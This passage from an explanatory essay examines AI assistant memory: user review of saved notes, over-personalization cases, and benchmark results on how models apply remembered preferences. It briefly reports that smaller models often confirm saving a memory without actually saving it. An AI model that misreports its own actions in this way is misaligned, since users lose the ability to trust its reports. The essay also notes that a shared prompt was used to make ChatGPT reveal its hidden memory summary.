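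She can also require approval for every change. If she is working at the terminal, the software immediately asks her about changes the model makes during the conversation. Changes from the background review or a messaging app go onto a pending list, where she can approve or reject them one at a time or all together. For a change to an existing entry, the list shows the entry's full text, and the software won't apply the change if someone has edited the entry since. Nous Research recommends this setting to users whose assistant has saved a wrong assumption about them.

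With an explicit file, the user can also check whether the assistant saved what it was told to remember. The most common complaint Nous Research receives about memory is from users who told the assistant to remember something, received a confirmation, and found the next day that it had forgotten. Usually the model had written the confirmation without saving anything, which smaller models often do.

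### Karpathy's wiki

Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, also favours a record that people can read, but he has the model write all of it. *LLM Wiki* (Karpathy, 2026) describes a collection of linked pages that a model builds from documents the user supplies. The documents stay unchanged in their own folder, and an instruction file such as `CLAUDE.md` sets out how the model should organize the pages. Most of his examples concern research and reading, but one is a record of the user's own goals, health and psychology.

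On 4 April 2026, the day he published this, Karpathy also praised a personal encyclopedia called Farzapedia in a post on X. In the post's opening, which betanews.fr reproduces, he compared it with an AI that "allegedly gets better the more you use it". He put explicitness first among its advantages. Blockchain.News' *Personal AI Knowledge Bases* (2026) summarizes his other reasons as owning the data, using universal file formats and being free to choose which AI reads the files.

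One new document can lead the model to edit 10 to 15 wiki pages. Karpathy prefers to add documents one at a time, read the summaries and check the changes, though he says others could add many at once with less supervision. He keeps the pages in Git, a system that stores every version of a file, so a user can see what changed and restore an earlier version. This is a good way to undo an error, but someone still has to find it, and 15 edited pages take much longer to check than a one-line rule.

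### Automatic notes as material for review

A Claude Code user takes a middle course in *Your AI assistant’s memory should belong to you* (2026). The user already kept a project record in Git when a search of the computer in July found 35 files of automatic notes in six directories. Some contained useful material that was recorded nowhere else. Others were duplicates or pointers to the main record. An earlier session had started creating the pointers without being asked.

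The essay first recommended switching such notes off or redirecting them. On 1 October its author changed that policy and now leaves them on in three coding assistants, as a "capture buffer" of material for the lasting record. At a checkpoint or at the end of the day, the author reviews the new notes, sets aside duplicates, checks where each useful item came from and copies it into the project record, which takes precedence if the two conflict.

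To test whether the record works, the author opens a new session and asks about one decision without giving away the answer. In the essay's example, the software may process an uploaded file only after someone has marked the upload complete. The assistant has to find the decision, explain that condition and name its source.

This arrangement keeps the main benefit of automatic notes, but unreviewed notes still reach the model. Claude Code loads its own index, so a wrong note can influence the work before the evening review, and the project record takes precedence only if the model follows it.

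### Do people keep reviewing?

One objection is that people get tired of reviewing notes. The journalist Casey Newton used to keep notes on the stories he was following. As the notes multiplied, he found them harder to track and grew reluctant to start new ones. He has since had a model build him a wiki of the kind Karpathy describes. Karpathy thinks people abandon wikis because the upkeep grows faster than the value. Both men are describing the work of writing and updating notes, which a model can take over. Reading what the model wrote takes less effort, but the user still has to do it if the notes are to be reviewed.

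People do overlook notes. The owner of the 35 files had already written about durable project memory but hadn't known how many files there were. People also easily tire of permission requests, which resemble a list of pending changes. Wu told Every that users asked for alerts because Claude Code might be waiting for permission while they were out getting coffee. One speaker, apparently the host Dan Shipper, said he used an option that skips all the requests.

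Willison (2025) quotes Mikhail Parakhin, who recalls that the team behind Bing's memory feature originally planned to let users see and edit their profiles. Users reacted angrily to descriptions such as "Has narcissistic tendencies", and the team hid the profiles. So at least some users read their profiles closely. Hiding the profiles ended the complaints but also prevented users from correcting what the profiles said.

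These anecdotes don't show how often ordinary users check their assistant's notes. In the earlier calculation, the average saving falls from 3.2 minutes per rule to 12 seconds if the programmer approves a whole list at a glance and catches only one wrong rule in twenty. She also believes that she has checked the rules she approved, including the wrong ones.

The damage also depends on whether unread changes take effect. With approval switched on in Hermes Agent, an unread change stays on the pending list, so the assistant stops learning and the user has to repeat herself. In Claude Diary, a wrong rule can take effect immediately if she runs `/reflect` and never opens `CLAUDE.md`. Supporters of review have good reason to prefer the pending list, but when the list is long, users may be tempted to approve everything together.

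Even a careful user can approve a rule without foreseeing how the model will apply it. The programmer who cut her commit messages to one line might well have accepted "prefers brief writing" without realizing that the model might also apply it to her design documents.

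## The case for using remembered preferences sparingly

The programmer's note about brief writing could cause trouble even though she had read it and agreed with it. A user can check that a note is true, but the assistant still has to judge whether it matters to each new request. People who favour using notes sparingly think assistants judge this badly and should ignore a note when in doubt.

Proponents of sparing use argue that most requests are ordinary. Someone who asks what an error message means, how to convert cups to grams or when a treaty took effect needs much the same answer as anyone else. Remembered preferences can do little except narrow or pad such an answer. Users can also correct a missing preference more easily than an unneeded one. If the assistant leaves out a preference that mattered, the user sees a generic answer and adds a sentence, but when an irrelevant preference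 has shaped an answer, she may never find out.

Let $p$ be the chance that a remembered item bears on the request, $b$ what the answer gains if it does, and $c$ what the answer loses if the assistant uses the item and it doesn't. On average, using the item pays when

$$p\,b > (1-p)\,c, \qquad\text{that is, when}\qquad p > \frac{c}{b+c}.$$

Using a remembered preference helps when it matters to the task and does harm when it doesn't. If the gain and the loss are equal, the assistant should use the preference only when it is more likely than not to matter. If the loss is three times the gain, the probability that it matters should be above 75%.

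### The divorce that kept coming up

Over-personalization means using remembered facts or preferences that are irrelevant to the request. Brian Del Rosario, a software engineer in Utah, described a case in the May 2026 Hindustan Times article *Your Chatbot Has a Long Memory. That Isn't Always a Good Thing*. He used chatbots for meal plans and scheduling, and had mentioned his wife and three children. After he and his wife separated, he had to tell the chatbot about the separation so that it wouldn't include her in plans for a trip.

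From then on, the chatbot kept bringing up the divorce. When he asked for help with his schedule, it suggested that he might be stretching himself thin because of the divorce. When he complained about a frustrating day at work, it blamed the divorce for his stress. It "wouldn't let go" even after he objected.

Del Rosario had supplied the fact himself and it was accurate, so he would probably have approved it in a review. Deleting it might have put his wife back into the travel plans. He needed a limit on where the fact applied. The chatbot caused a similar problem by bringing up his diet when he was looking for restaurants on holiday. Mike Taylor, a consultant at Every, once mentioned that he was a British expat and later got a recommendation for a "proper pint", although he had moved to America partly for its dive bars.

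These users could see what had gone wrong. Joshua Joseph, chief AI scientist at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, worries about effects that are harder to spot. In one hypothetical example, a user mentions money worries in passing, and weeks later the chatbot's career advice favours higher-paying jobs without mentioning the reason. Users would rarely complain about this kind of error because it is hard to notice.

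### Willison and the hidden summary

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, objected to ChatGPT's memory feature soon after it began drawing on all of a user's past chats in April 2025. In *I really don't like ChatGPT's new memory dossier*, Willison (2025) describes uploading a photo of his dog and asking ChatGPT to dress it in a pelican costume. ChatGPT added a large sign reading "Half Moon Bay", the Californian town where he lives. When he asked why, ChatGPT replied that the sign suited the setting and that he had mentioned being there before.

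A model's account of its own reasons isn't reliable evidence, but Willison found other evidence in this case. Using a prompt that other users had shared, he got ChatGPT to print the summary of past chats that the software was adding to each new conversation. It included his town, his fondness for pelicans, his programming interests, and how many recent messages had been "good" or "bad" interactions.

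Willison objects to losing control over what text the model receives. He gets good results by choosing that text carefully, and the hidden summary added text he hadn't chosen. The summary also spoiled an experiment in which he asked a model to work out where he had taken a photo. His past chats revealed the town, so he had to start again.

He concedes that ChatGPT's summary was better than he had feared and that it kept well-chosen details from his sillier conversations. But even a well-written summary would have spoiled the experiment, which needed a model with no information about him.

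### Ignore, support or dominate

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, January 2026) introduced RPEval, a test of how often assistants misjudge when a preference applies. It has three possible answers: ignore the preference, let it support a recommendation, or let it dominate. An assistant recommending books should ignore a user's love of the colour blue. A taste for spicy food can support a restaurant recommendation, though other suggestions are welcome too. If the user is a vegetarian, that should dominate, because suggesting a steakhouse would be a plain mistake.

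Feng and colleagues wrote 20 everyday scenarios, such as planning a family trip, and had GPT-4.1 expand them to 100. For each scenario, the model wrote short requests of the kind people send to assistants, about 800 in all. Given a request and one of the three labels, it then invented preferences that would make the label correct. After automatic checks, 8,255 examples remained. Two people labelled about 1,000 of them without seeing the model's label, and 953 of these became the test set.

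When annotators disagreed with the model's label, they read its reasoning, and the example stayed in the test if the reasoning changed their minds. This tilts the test slightly towards the model's labels, but it affected only about 4% of the examples. The right choice is to ignore the preference in 691 of the 953 cases. That share reflects the design of the test, not the mix of requests real users send.

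The table shows how often people and models correctly labeled a single preference. The models were instructed to decide whether the preference applied.

| | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |

With several preferences at once, people labelled all of them correctly in 73% of cases, and no model managed more than 6%.

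When the models wrote full answers, they seldom left out a relevant preference. More often they built the whole answer around an irrelevant one, an error that Feng and colleagues call a filter bubble. For example, when a parent who liked high-protein food asked for vegetable dishes for a child, GPT-4.1 added chicken, beef or shrimp to most of them. The models also often added unnecessary extras. A user who liked elegant tableware asked what to pack for camping with a dog and got a list that included a mini vase. Some answers were impractical or even unsafe. When a user who liked challenging routes asked for a family drive, the model proposed a gravel road and a hike on an unrestored part of the Great Wall.

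Feng and colleagues trace these errors to models reusing words from their context. In one example, the memory described a user who enjoyed lively reunions, and the user asked for a present for a moody cat. Words such as "lively" and "reunion" had almost no chance of appearing in the answer without the memory and became much more likely with it. Feng and colleagues also conclude that stronger models are worse at ignoring preferences, but their evidence is mixed because the smallest model, Qwen2.5-7B, was the worst at labelling these cases and the best at leaving the preference out of a written answer.

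Newer models have the same difficulty. *PairPref* (Lu, Wu and Zhang, 2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, on pairs of cases with the same preference and request but different circumstances, so that the preference should guide only one of the two answers. The models used the preference in both answers in 71% to 92% of the scored pairs. In one pair, a user who drinks only hand-poured coffee had just enough credit on a wristband for coffee from the self-serve urn. Claude Opus 5 told the user to skip the urn and visit another shop later.

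The models did better when choosing from four ready-made replies, so part of the trouble seems to come from writing the reply. Lu and colleagues also excluded answers that offered both options, such as one coffee for each level of credit. Some users would be happy with such an answer, so the scores may understate how useful the models are.

### A remedy that helps most when nothing applies

Feng and colleagues propose a method called RP-Reasoner, which has the model consider why the user worded the request as she did. Suppose she likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for something to help her sleep. If she had wanted a strong rhythm, she would probably have asked for something else. In symbols, with $i$ for what the user intends, $q$ for her request and $m$ for the memory,

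$$P(i \mid q, m) \propto P_{\text{user}}(q \mid i, m)\; P(i \mid m).$$

The first factor on the right is the probability that a user with this intention would word the request this way. The second is the probability that someone with these preferences would have this intention. The model ranks the three labels by each factor without calculating either probability, then adds each label's two ranks and picks the label with the lowest total.

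When given a single irrelevant preference, GPT-5 left it out of 72% of its written answers, up from 7%. Several preferences were harder to handle. When all of them were irrelevant, GPT-5 handled every one correctly in 55% of cases, up from 0%. When only some were relevant, its success rate rose from 1% to 4%, and GPT-4.1's stayed at 1%. Most of the improvement therefore came from ignoring every preference, but a real memory file usually contains both relevant and irrelevant ones.

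Feng and colleagues also tried the method on failures from a commercial assistant and report that it fixed about 80% of them. On the same failures, just reminding the model that some preferences might not fit made its answers worse. The method needs roughly twice as much reasoning as an ordinary step-by-step prompt, which is a lot of extra reasoning for requests that don't need remembered preferences.

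### What people choose when the memories are their own

In these tests, someone other than the user decides which preferences matter. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), researchers at Cambridge, Stanford and other universities instead had 87 people judge answers to their own past questions. The participants ran a prompt in their ChatGPT accounts to produce a profile and a list of recent questions, then edited the profile and added events from the past month.

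For each question, the software retrieved nine memories. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro or Claude Opus 5 then wrote one answer with the memories and one without. Participants chose the answer they would rather receive, and the labels didn't show which one used the memories. The researchers also tested three versions of the instructions: use a memory only if it would meaningfully improve the answer (conservative), personalize where relevant (ordinary), and look for connections to the user's life (aggressive).

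| What participants chose | Conservative instructions | Ordinary instructions | Aggressive instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The answer with memories | 43.3% | 38.7% | 34.6% |
| The answer without | 40.6% | 41.9% | 49.3% |
| About the same | 16.1% | 19.4% | 16.2% |

The clearest result is that instructing the model to personalize more made people like its answers less. Under ordinary instructions, preferences differed by model in a way the averages don't show. Participants more often preferred answers that used memory with GPT-5.2 and Claude, but with Gemini they chose the answer without memory about twice as often as the one with it.

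One participant asked whether to watch "them" in one sitting. The memories showed that "them" meant a Spider-Man trilogy, and the participant slightly preferred the answer that used the memories. Another participant asked when to work on a presentation. The answer with memories suggested noon, when the participant was usually most productive, but the participant strongly preferred the general plan in the answer without memories.

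A language model picked the pairs in which memory changed the answer most, so the 821 judgements aren't representative of a typical day's requests. When ten participants judged some pairs again three days later, they favoured the same answer only 68% of the time.

The researchers then used the 291 clearest judgements to build a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer. Developers use such predictions to train assistants. A language model read examples of people's choices and proposed reasons for them, which in one run came down to twelve features. Three concerned memory: how relevant the memories were to the question, whether they justified what the answer assumed about the user, and whether the answer assumed more than the question had established. The other nine covered such things as length and headings. The reward model compares the two answers on each feature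 and estimates

$$P(\text{user prefers the answer with memories}) = \sigma(w_0 + \mathbf{w}\cdot\mathbf{x}),$$

where $\mathbf{x}$ holds the feature values, $\mathbf{w}$ the learned weights, $w_0$ is a constant, and $\sigma$ turns the total into a probability.

People tended to prefer the answer with memories more when the memories were relevant (a weight of +0.386) and justified its assumptions (+0.323), and less when it made unwarranted assumptions (−0.201). But the two largest weights were for having more headings (+0.646) and being longer (+0.571), so much of what the model learned has nothing to do with memory.

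The reward model predicted the choice correctly 72.8% of the time for people whose judgements were not in its training data. Always guessing the answer without memories would have scored 55.0%, and GPT-5.2 scored 58.1% as a judge. The memory features alone reached 62.5% and the other features alone reached 67.0%, so both contributed to the full model's accuracy.

GPT-5.2 favoured the answer with memories in 67.2% of the pairs, while the participants favoured it in 45.0%. A developer who relies on a judge like this would probably build an assistant that personalizes more than its users want. We don't know whether the new reward model would prevent this, because the researchers have not yet trained an assistant with it.

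### Ways to hold memory back

Users and developers can limit memory in several ways. The table applies them to Del Rosario's divorce and to his children's need for car seats, which he was glad the chatbot remembered.

| Limit | The divorce | The car seats |
|---|---|---|
| Memory off | Never comes up | He mentions them for every trip |
| Temporary chat | Stays out of that chat | Missing from that chat |
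| Memory within one project | Comes up only in the family project | Available for trips he plans there |
| Search on request | Comes up if a search finds it | Available if the assistant searches |
| Instructions on topics | Stays in memory, with an order not to raise it | Available everywhere |

Taylor and Joseph both keep memory off. This is the simplest rule, but it works only if the user finds every memory setting. Daring Fireball's *ChatGPT Can Now Remember and Reference All Your Previous Chats* (2025) pointed out that in April 2025 ChatGPT had separate settings for saved memories and chat history.

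A temporary chat lets the user turn off memory for one session and leave it on for others. Daring Fireball compares it to a browser's incognito mode. The user has to think of it beforehand, which is easy when they plan to ask a sensitive question but harder when a complaint about work leads to remarks about a divorce.

Willison asked for memory confined to a project, so that he could learn woodworking from an imaginary pangolin without affecting his other chats. OpenAI released project-only memory in August 2025. In *Biased or Personalized?* (2026), a study of 20 people who used ChatGPT for software work, participants tended to prefer project memory to personal memory. Del Rosario created a similar separation by using different chatbots for different parts of his life. The drawback is that preferences don't carry over, as the programmer found when Claude Code kept her commit-message preference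 in a single repository.

Sorting memories by subject helps less than keeping them separate. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) grouped memories by area of life but still gave the model all of them. Across seven models, their best version reduced leakage between areas by 8.8% on average, without making the answers less useful.

Searching only on request keeps memories out of the context window until they are needed. Willison liked a version of Claude's memory that worked through two search tools, because he could see when the assistant consulted past chats. Much of the benefit disappears if the software searches before every answer. *OP-Bench* (2026), another test of over-personalization, reports that memory systems retrieved memories even for unrelated requests, and that models then gave those memories too much attention.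 Better matching may not solve this. When Feng and colleagues used similarity of meaning to decide how a preference applied, they got only 36% of cases right.

*PReMind* (2026) therefore has a separate test for the decision to search. The assistant receives a photo and a request, and must decide whether the photo is enough or the answer depends on a personal fact.

Users can keep a fact stored but restrict its use by giving the assistant instructions about topics. ChatGPT accepts these instructions on its summary page, and Google says its users can block specific information from resurfacing while leaving personalization on. Unless the software enforces such instructions, they work only if the model follows them. Lu and colleagues found that a stricter prompt helped models choose between ready-made replies but helped much less when the models wrote their own. A user who needs certainty is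 better off keeping the text out of the context window.

### Repetition and the allergy

Someone with a peanut allergy shouldn't have to mention it every time she asks for a recipe. She may forget, and the assistant can't ask about every possible danger. Under the earlier formula, if missing the allergy would do a thousand times as much harm as mentioning it needlessly, the assistant should take it into account whenever there is more than about a 0.1% chance that it matters. That covers almost any request about food. The allergy is a good objection to switching memory off, but it is consistent with a rule that accounts for how much is at stake.

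A remembered preference for short answers can lead an assistant to leave out critical information. In *Remembered as Brief*, Cahyono (2026) tested five models on 100 everyday decisions, each with saved facts that create a risk. In one, the saved facts include the user's attached garage, and the user asks where to put a generator out of the rain without mentioning the garage or carbon monoxide. With only the facts in memory, between 4% and 16% of answers left out something critical, depending on the model. Adding "Prefers short, simple answers" raised this to between 12% and 64%, and most of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing.

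Cahyono had the model first list what the user must know, based on her question and the saved facts, and then apply her preferences. In four of the five models, this restored more of the missing content than telling the model not to leave out important information. A language model wrote the scenarios and one person reviewed them, so the exact rates may not carry over to ordinary use. Still, the order of steps is sensible. For example, the assistant should account for a user's allergy in its recommendation before it shortens the explanation to suit her taste for brevity.

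Having to repeat preferences is also a real drawback. Participants in *Biased or Personalized?* generally liked personalization when it saved them effort, and pasting in a short document of standing preferences saves only some of that effort. Del Rosario still values an assistant that knows about his children, his work and his mother's death, and says it feels good to be seen. Temporary chats pose a particular risk to users who are used to memory, because someone whose assistant has allowed for her allergy for months may not think to mention it in a chat that has no record of it.

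## Whether accumulated records improve the assistant's work

A user who leaves memory switched on presumably expects the assistant to get better, which could mean that it recalls facts about her, applies her preferences without a reminder, saves her effort, or produces better work. For example, a programmer might want one-line commit messages. The assistant has recalled a fact if it answers correctly when she asks what she prefers, and it has applied her preference if it writes one line without being reminded. It saves her effort only if she spends less time on commit messages overall, including time spent reading the assistant's notes. The work is better only if her colleagues find the history of the code easier to follow, which one-line messages may or may not help with.

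Recall of a preference, its application, reduced effort and better work don't always occur together. The models in Cahyono's test applied a preference for short answers but left out warnings that the user needed, so the answers took less time to read but were worse. Researchers mostly test recall and application, because they can check an answer against a known fact. To test effort or quality, they would need to compare people doing real work using an assistant with memory and a similar group doing the same work using one without it.

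### OpenAI's scores from 2024 to 2026

OpenAI built a separate test for each of three aims. In the first, a good answer depends on a fact about the user, such as which camera she owns. The second checks whether ChatGPT follows a preference, for example by suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian who asks for help preparing meals. In the third, the right answer depends on how much time has passed since the user said something.

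Press reports give these success rates for the three generations of ChatGPT's memory:

| Test | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalling facts | 41.5% | 67.9% | 82.8% |
| Following preferences | 31.4% | – | 71.3% |
| Allowing for the passage of time | 9.4% (uncertain) | – | 75.1% |

The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* reports the scores for facts and preferences. KOCPC, a Taiwanese technology site, confirms the dates of the two preference scores and reports the 75.1% figure. The 9.4% figure comes from a blog post, AI Tool Briefing's *ChatGPT Memory Just Got a Major Overhaul*, and deserves less trust than the other figures.

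The 2026 system recalls facts much better than the first one did, failing 17.2% of prompts on the factual test compared with 58.5%. It still fails more than one in four of the prompts that depend on a preference.

These numbers are hard to interpret because OpenAI's account of the tests omits the number of prompts, who or what graded the answers, and whether all three memory systems ran with the same language model. If each ran with the model in use at the time, some of the improvement came from the newer models and not from changes to memory.

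OpenAI also gives scores only for its different memory systems, not for ChatGPT with memory off. This hardly matters for the factual test, because an assistant with no record of the user's camera can't name it. It matters more for the preference test, since some meal plans are vegetarian by chance. On the test of the passage of time, an assistant with no memory might beat one whose memory is out of date. Without a record of the trip to Singapore, for example, ChatGPT would have had no reason to recommend restaurants there to a user who had gone home, and might have asked where she was. Part of the improvement on this test may therefore come from fixing a problem that memory had caused.

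Judging by the prompts OpenAI describes, the tests also seem to measure only whether ChatGPT correctly uses stored information when it matters. An assistant that mentioned the user's camera in every conversation could score just as well. To detect the over-personalization that Feng and colleagues found, OpenAI would have to include prompts for which the right response is not to use the stored information.

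A higher average can also hide losses that matter to particular users. In *Dreaming V3 Sacrifices Real Personalization for Compute Savings*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a paying subscriber who had used ChatGPT daily for over a year complains about the 2026 system. The subscriber had treated the old list of saved memories as a notebook and trusted ChatGPT to use whatever was in it. The new system decides what is important, often wrongly in the subscriber's view. One complaint can't overturn OpenAI's scores, but ChatGPT could recall twice as many facts as before and still lose the few that this subscriber relied on.

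### Tests with fixed transcripts

Researchers outside OpenAI began with tests that anyone could repeat. LongMemEval, the 2024 benchmark that OpenClaw's designers cite, tests the assistant with questions about a long conversation history. Cheng and colleagues list two versions, with histories of about 115,000 and 1.5 million tokens. LongMemEval measures whether the software finds the right passages and whether the assistant answers correctly, so it is mainly a test of recall. PrefEval, from 2025, tests whether the assistant applies a user's preferences. It found that models follow a preference less reliably as a conversation grows longer, which is why OpenClaw phrases preferences as orders.

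Fixed transcripts make a test like LongMemEval easy to run and repeat, but they prevent it from measuring how an assistant's own choices affect what it learns. Suppose a user mentions that she has started teaching a choir. One assistant asks whether the singers are beginners, and another immediately offers warm-up exercises. Only the first now has something useful to write down. If both assistants later read the first one's transcript, they may do equally well on a question about the singers, even though the second never asked about them.

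Cheng and colleagues built AMemGym to keep this difference in the test. A model reads the profile of a fictional person, writes questions that this person might ask, and lists the facts an assistant would need to answer each one well. It then generates a series of life events that change those facts, and remarks in which the user reveals the new facts. For each question, it writes a different correct answer for every relevant combination of facts. The researchers therefore know which answer is right even though the assistant's replies can change the course of the conversation.

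The standard version has 20 simulated users, each with ten multiple-choice questions. The assistant answers all the questions at the start and again after each of ten rounds of changes, for a total of 2,200 answers. The right answer to a question about how to run a choir rehearsal might change between rounds two and seven because the choir has improved.

People checked samples of the material and judged that the simulated users had almost always conveyed the necessary facts (a quality score of 99.1%) and had rarely contradicted themselves. That is good for a benchmark, but it also makes the simulated users easier to learn from than real ones. A programmer who silently accepts a commit message, for example, conveys much less, and what she conveys may be ambiguous.

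### What AMemGym found

Cheng and colleagues report a memory score, which separates memory from general ability:

$$\text{memory score} = \frac{p - p_0}{p_1 - p_0}.$$

Here $p$ is the share of questions the assistant answers correctly, $p_0$ is the share it would get by guessing, and $p_1$ is its share when the researchers give it the user's current facts. A score of 0 means the assistant does no better than guessing, and a score of 1 means it does as well as if it remembered everything. For example, if guessing gives 25% and having the user's current facts gives 85%, a memory score of 0.291 corresponds to about 42% correct answers.

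All the models answered more than 80% of the questions correctly when they were given the facts directly. When they had to rely on the whole conversation so far, most fell below half that level as the history grew, and some did no better than guessing in the later rounds. This is probably the best argument for keeping a condensed record, since the models could use the information well enough when it was short and current.

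The kind of record makes a large difference. The table shows memory scores for GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, with several kinds of memory. Each system held its own conversations in the live test, and built its memory from conversations that GPT-4.1 had held in the other test.

| Kind of memory | Live conversations | Fixed transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Selected notes, 30 retrieved per question | 0.291 | 0.253 |
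| Selected notes, 10 retrieved | 0.275 | 0.273 |
| Selected notes, 50 retrieved | 0.251 | 0.248 |
| Search of the original conversation | 0.227 | 0.241 |
| Whole conversation in the context window | 0.203 | 0.198 |
| Condensed notes, always in the context window | 0.172 | 0.199 |

Selected notes with a search did best, which supports letting the assistant decide what to write down. But the system in the bottom row also lets the model choose what to write, and it did worse than keeping the whole conversation. It is also the system most like a memory file that loads in full at the start of every session. Cheng and colleagues think it filters too aggressively and loses information that later questions need.

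This comparison is somewhat unfair to memory files because the conversations were short enough to keep in full, averaging between 60,000 and 140,000 tokens depending on the model. After a year of daily use, keeping all the text usually won't be possible, and without a memory file the assistant will start with no record of the user's past work. Even so, the result gives reason to doubt that a shorter record is always better.

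The live test and the fixed transcripts also support different recommendations. Retrieving 30 notes worked better than retrieving 10 in live conversations, but retrieving 10 worked better on fixed transcripts. When Cheng and colleagues ranked the systems on fixed transcripts, the best system from the live test came fourth. A developer who relied on transcripts would have chosen the setting that worked less well in live conversations, although the gaps are small, and with 20 simulated users some of them may be due to chance. For models that kept the whole conversation, the two methods produced mostly the same ranking.

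Scores also depend heavily on which model reads the records. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 0.336 when given the whole conversation and no separate notes, which was higher than any memory system that used GPT-4.1 mini. Developers who report that their assistant improved after they added memory should therefore check that they didn't change the model at the same time.

### Where the failures occur

Cheng and colleagues also asked the assistants directly for each fact, which let them sort the failures into three kinds. In a write failure, the assistant can't state the fact even just after the user has revealed it. In a read failure, it could state the fact then but can't later. In a utilization failure, it can state every fact the question requires but still picks the wrong answer.

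For the condensed notes that always load, the failure rates were 0.293 for writing, 0.242 for reading and 0.118 for utilization. So missing facts caused more than four times as many failures as facts the assistant knew but didn't use properly. AMemGym doesn't test whether an assistant can recognize that a fact is irrelevant, because every question depends on the user's circumstances. Its results therefore don't necessarily conflict with the evidence on over-personalization, in which models had the right facts and used them badly.

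Changes that reduced one kind of failure often increased another. The best system kept at least the four latest messages in the context window alongside the notes it retrieved. When Cheng and colleagues removed those messages, read failures almost disappeared, probably because the model no longer had to reconcile two sources. But the memory score fell from 0.291 to 0.261. The recent messages had given the model more context for deciding what to write and kept new facts available until it wrote them down.

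The researchers also let an assistant improve its own note-taking instructions. After each cycle, a model read feedback on the assistant's performance and rewrote the instructions. It replaced a vague direction to record "skill levels" with a detailed rule about teaching approaches, and added a heading for choir logistics. The memory score for the condensed notes rose from 0.172 to 0.197.

Feedback that gave only the test questions led to that same score, as did feedback that also included the assistant's answers and the correct ones. Knowing what people will ask apparently accounted for most of the improvement, perhaps because it shows which details are worth keeping. A deployed assistant can't see future questions, so it has to guess them from past requests, which works best for a user whose work is repetitive.

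### From recalling facts to making suggestions

A more recent system, *QUMem* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), does much of its processing when the user makes a request. It divides past conversations into episodes and extracts three kinds of memory from each: facts, preferences and what Wang and colleagues call transferable insights. In one of their examples, the fact is that a user has joined a swimming club, and the preference is that she likes classes with a supportive atmosphere. The transferable insight is the more general observation that she tends to choose low-pressure places to exercise, which the assistant could use to suggest a climbing gym.

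When a new request arrives, one model call identifies what the assistant needs to know about the user. A second plans the searches, and a third combines the results into a description of the user's current situation. The third call can take account of how a preference has changed and where it applies. The model that writes the answer receives this description along with the request.

Wang and colleagues tested QUMem on PersonaMem, in which the assistant reads a user's conversation history and picks the best of four replies. With Gemini 3.5 Flash as the underlying model, QUMem chose correctly 70.58% of the time, against 63.29% for Mem0, the best of the three other memory systems they tested. With GPT-4o mini, the figures were 61.02% and 52.99%. Gemini with Mem0 did slightly better than GPT-4o mini with QUMem, another sign of how much the underlying model affects accuracy.

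The questions fall into seven categories, which makes it possible to compare recall with the use of what the assistant recalls. These are the results with Gemini:

| What the question requires | Mem0 | QUMem |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a fact the user shared | 76.57% | 83.30% |
| Recall why a preference changed | 85.57% | 92.37% |
| Acknowledge the latest preference | 74.36% | 77.05% |
| Follow how a preference has changed | 59.57% | 69.36% |
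| Recommend something that fits a preference | 65.79% | 75.73% |
| Apply what it knows in a new setting | 55.93% | 71.33% |
| Suggest a new idea | 38.94% | 46.19% |

Both systems did well when the record contained the answer. They did much worse at suggesting new ideas, where guessing would be right 25% of the time. A user who asks for a holiday idea wants one that suits her and that she hasn't thought of. An accurate account of her earlier holidays helps, but it doesn't supply the idea. Wang and colleagues draw a similar distinction between inferring what someone prefers and suggesting something new that suits them.

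QUMem's largest gain over Mem0 was about 15 percentage points, on applying knowledge to a new setting, while its gain on acknowledging the latest preference was less than 3 points. This pattern suggests that much of the benefit comes from interpreting the record, not just from finding the right line in it. When Wang and colleagues removed the step that interprets the record at the time of the request, GPT-4o mini's score fell by 6.5 points. Removing the division into episodes lowered it by 2.6 points.

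OpenClaw attributes the failures of memory systems mainly to what gets written. The failure rates in AMemGym offer some support, because writing was the largest single source of failure for the condensed notes. But the results for QUMem suggest that even a good record needs considerable processing when it is used, whereas OpenClaw does most of its processing the night before.

Wang and colleagues report that QUMem used about 1,200 tokens per message to build its memory, compared with 6,400 for Mem0 and more than 13,000 for Zep, another system they tested. Those figures cover only building the memory, not the three additional steps, which run while the user waits for an answer. A fair comparison would include those steps too.

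### From suggestions to finished tasks

Choosing a good reply from four is easier than carrying out a task for the user, so Wang and colleagues also used KnowU-Bench, which tests whether agents on mobile devices can work out a user's preferences from past behaviour and act on them. With GPT-4o mini, QUMem completed 17.4% of the tasks, compared with 12.8% for Mem0, 11.6% for Zep and 9.3% for A-MEM.

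QUMem's lead over Mem0 is smaller than it looks. All the reported percentages fit a set of 86 tasks, half easy and half hard. If there were 86, QUMem completed 15 and Mem0 completed 11, a difference that could easily be luck. GPT-4o mini is also small and old by 2026 standards, so a current model would probably complete many more tasks.

The more serious gap is that Wang and colleagues compared QUMem only with other memory systems. An agent with no memory might have completed 5% of the tasks or 12%, which would imply very different benefits from memory. Their PersonaMem results have the same gap. Both sets of results show which way of keeping a record works best on these tests, but not how much keeping a record helps.

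According to a blog post by Glasp, a software vendor, the legal AI company Harvey found a much larger effect, with its agents completing roughly six times as many tasks once they could carry workarounds from one session to the next. This account is second-hand, and "six times" could mean a rise from 2% to 12% or from 15% to 90%. The result also concerns workarounds, which tell the agent how to get past obstacles that would otherwise stop it, so remembering one can easily turn a failure into a success. Remembering a user's taste in commit messages rarely does that, so evidence that memory helps with workarounds shouldn't count as evidence that it helps with preferences.

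### When memory saves effort

A user presumably saves time if she doesn't have to repeat herself. The underwater photographer in OpenAI's example no longer has to list her equipment. But an assistant that usually but not always remembers also creates work, because the user has to notice when it has forgotten.

Let $s$ be the time it takes to state a preference in a request, $f$ the chance that the assistant fails to apply it from memory, and $k$ the time it takes to notice the failure and put it right. Relying on memory saves time on average when

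$$f\,k < s.$$

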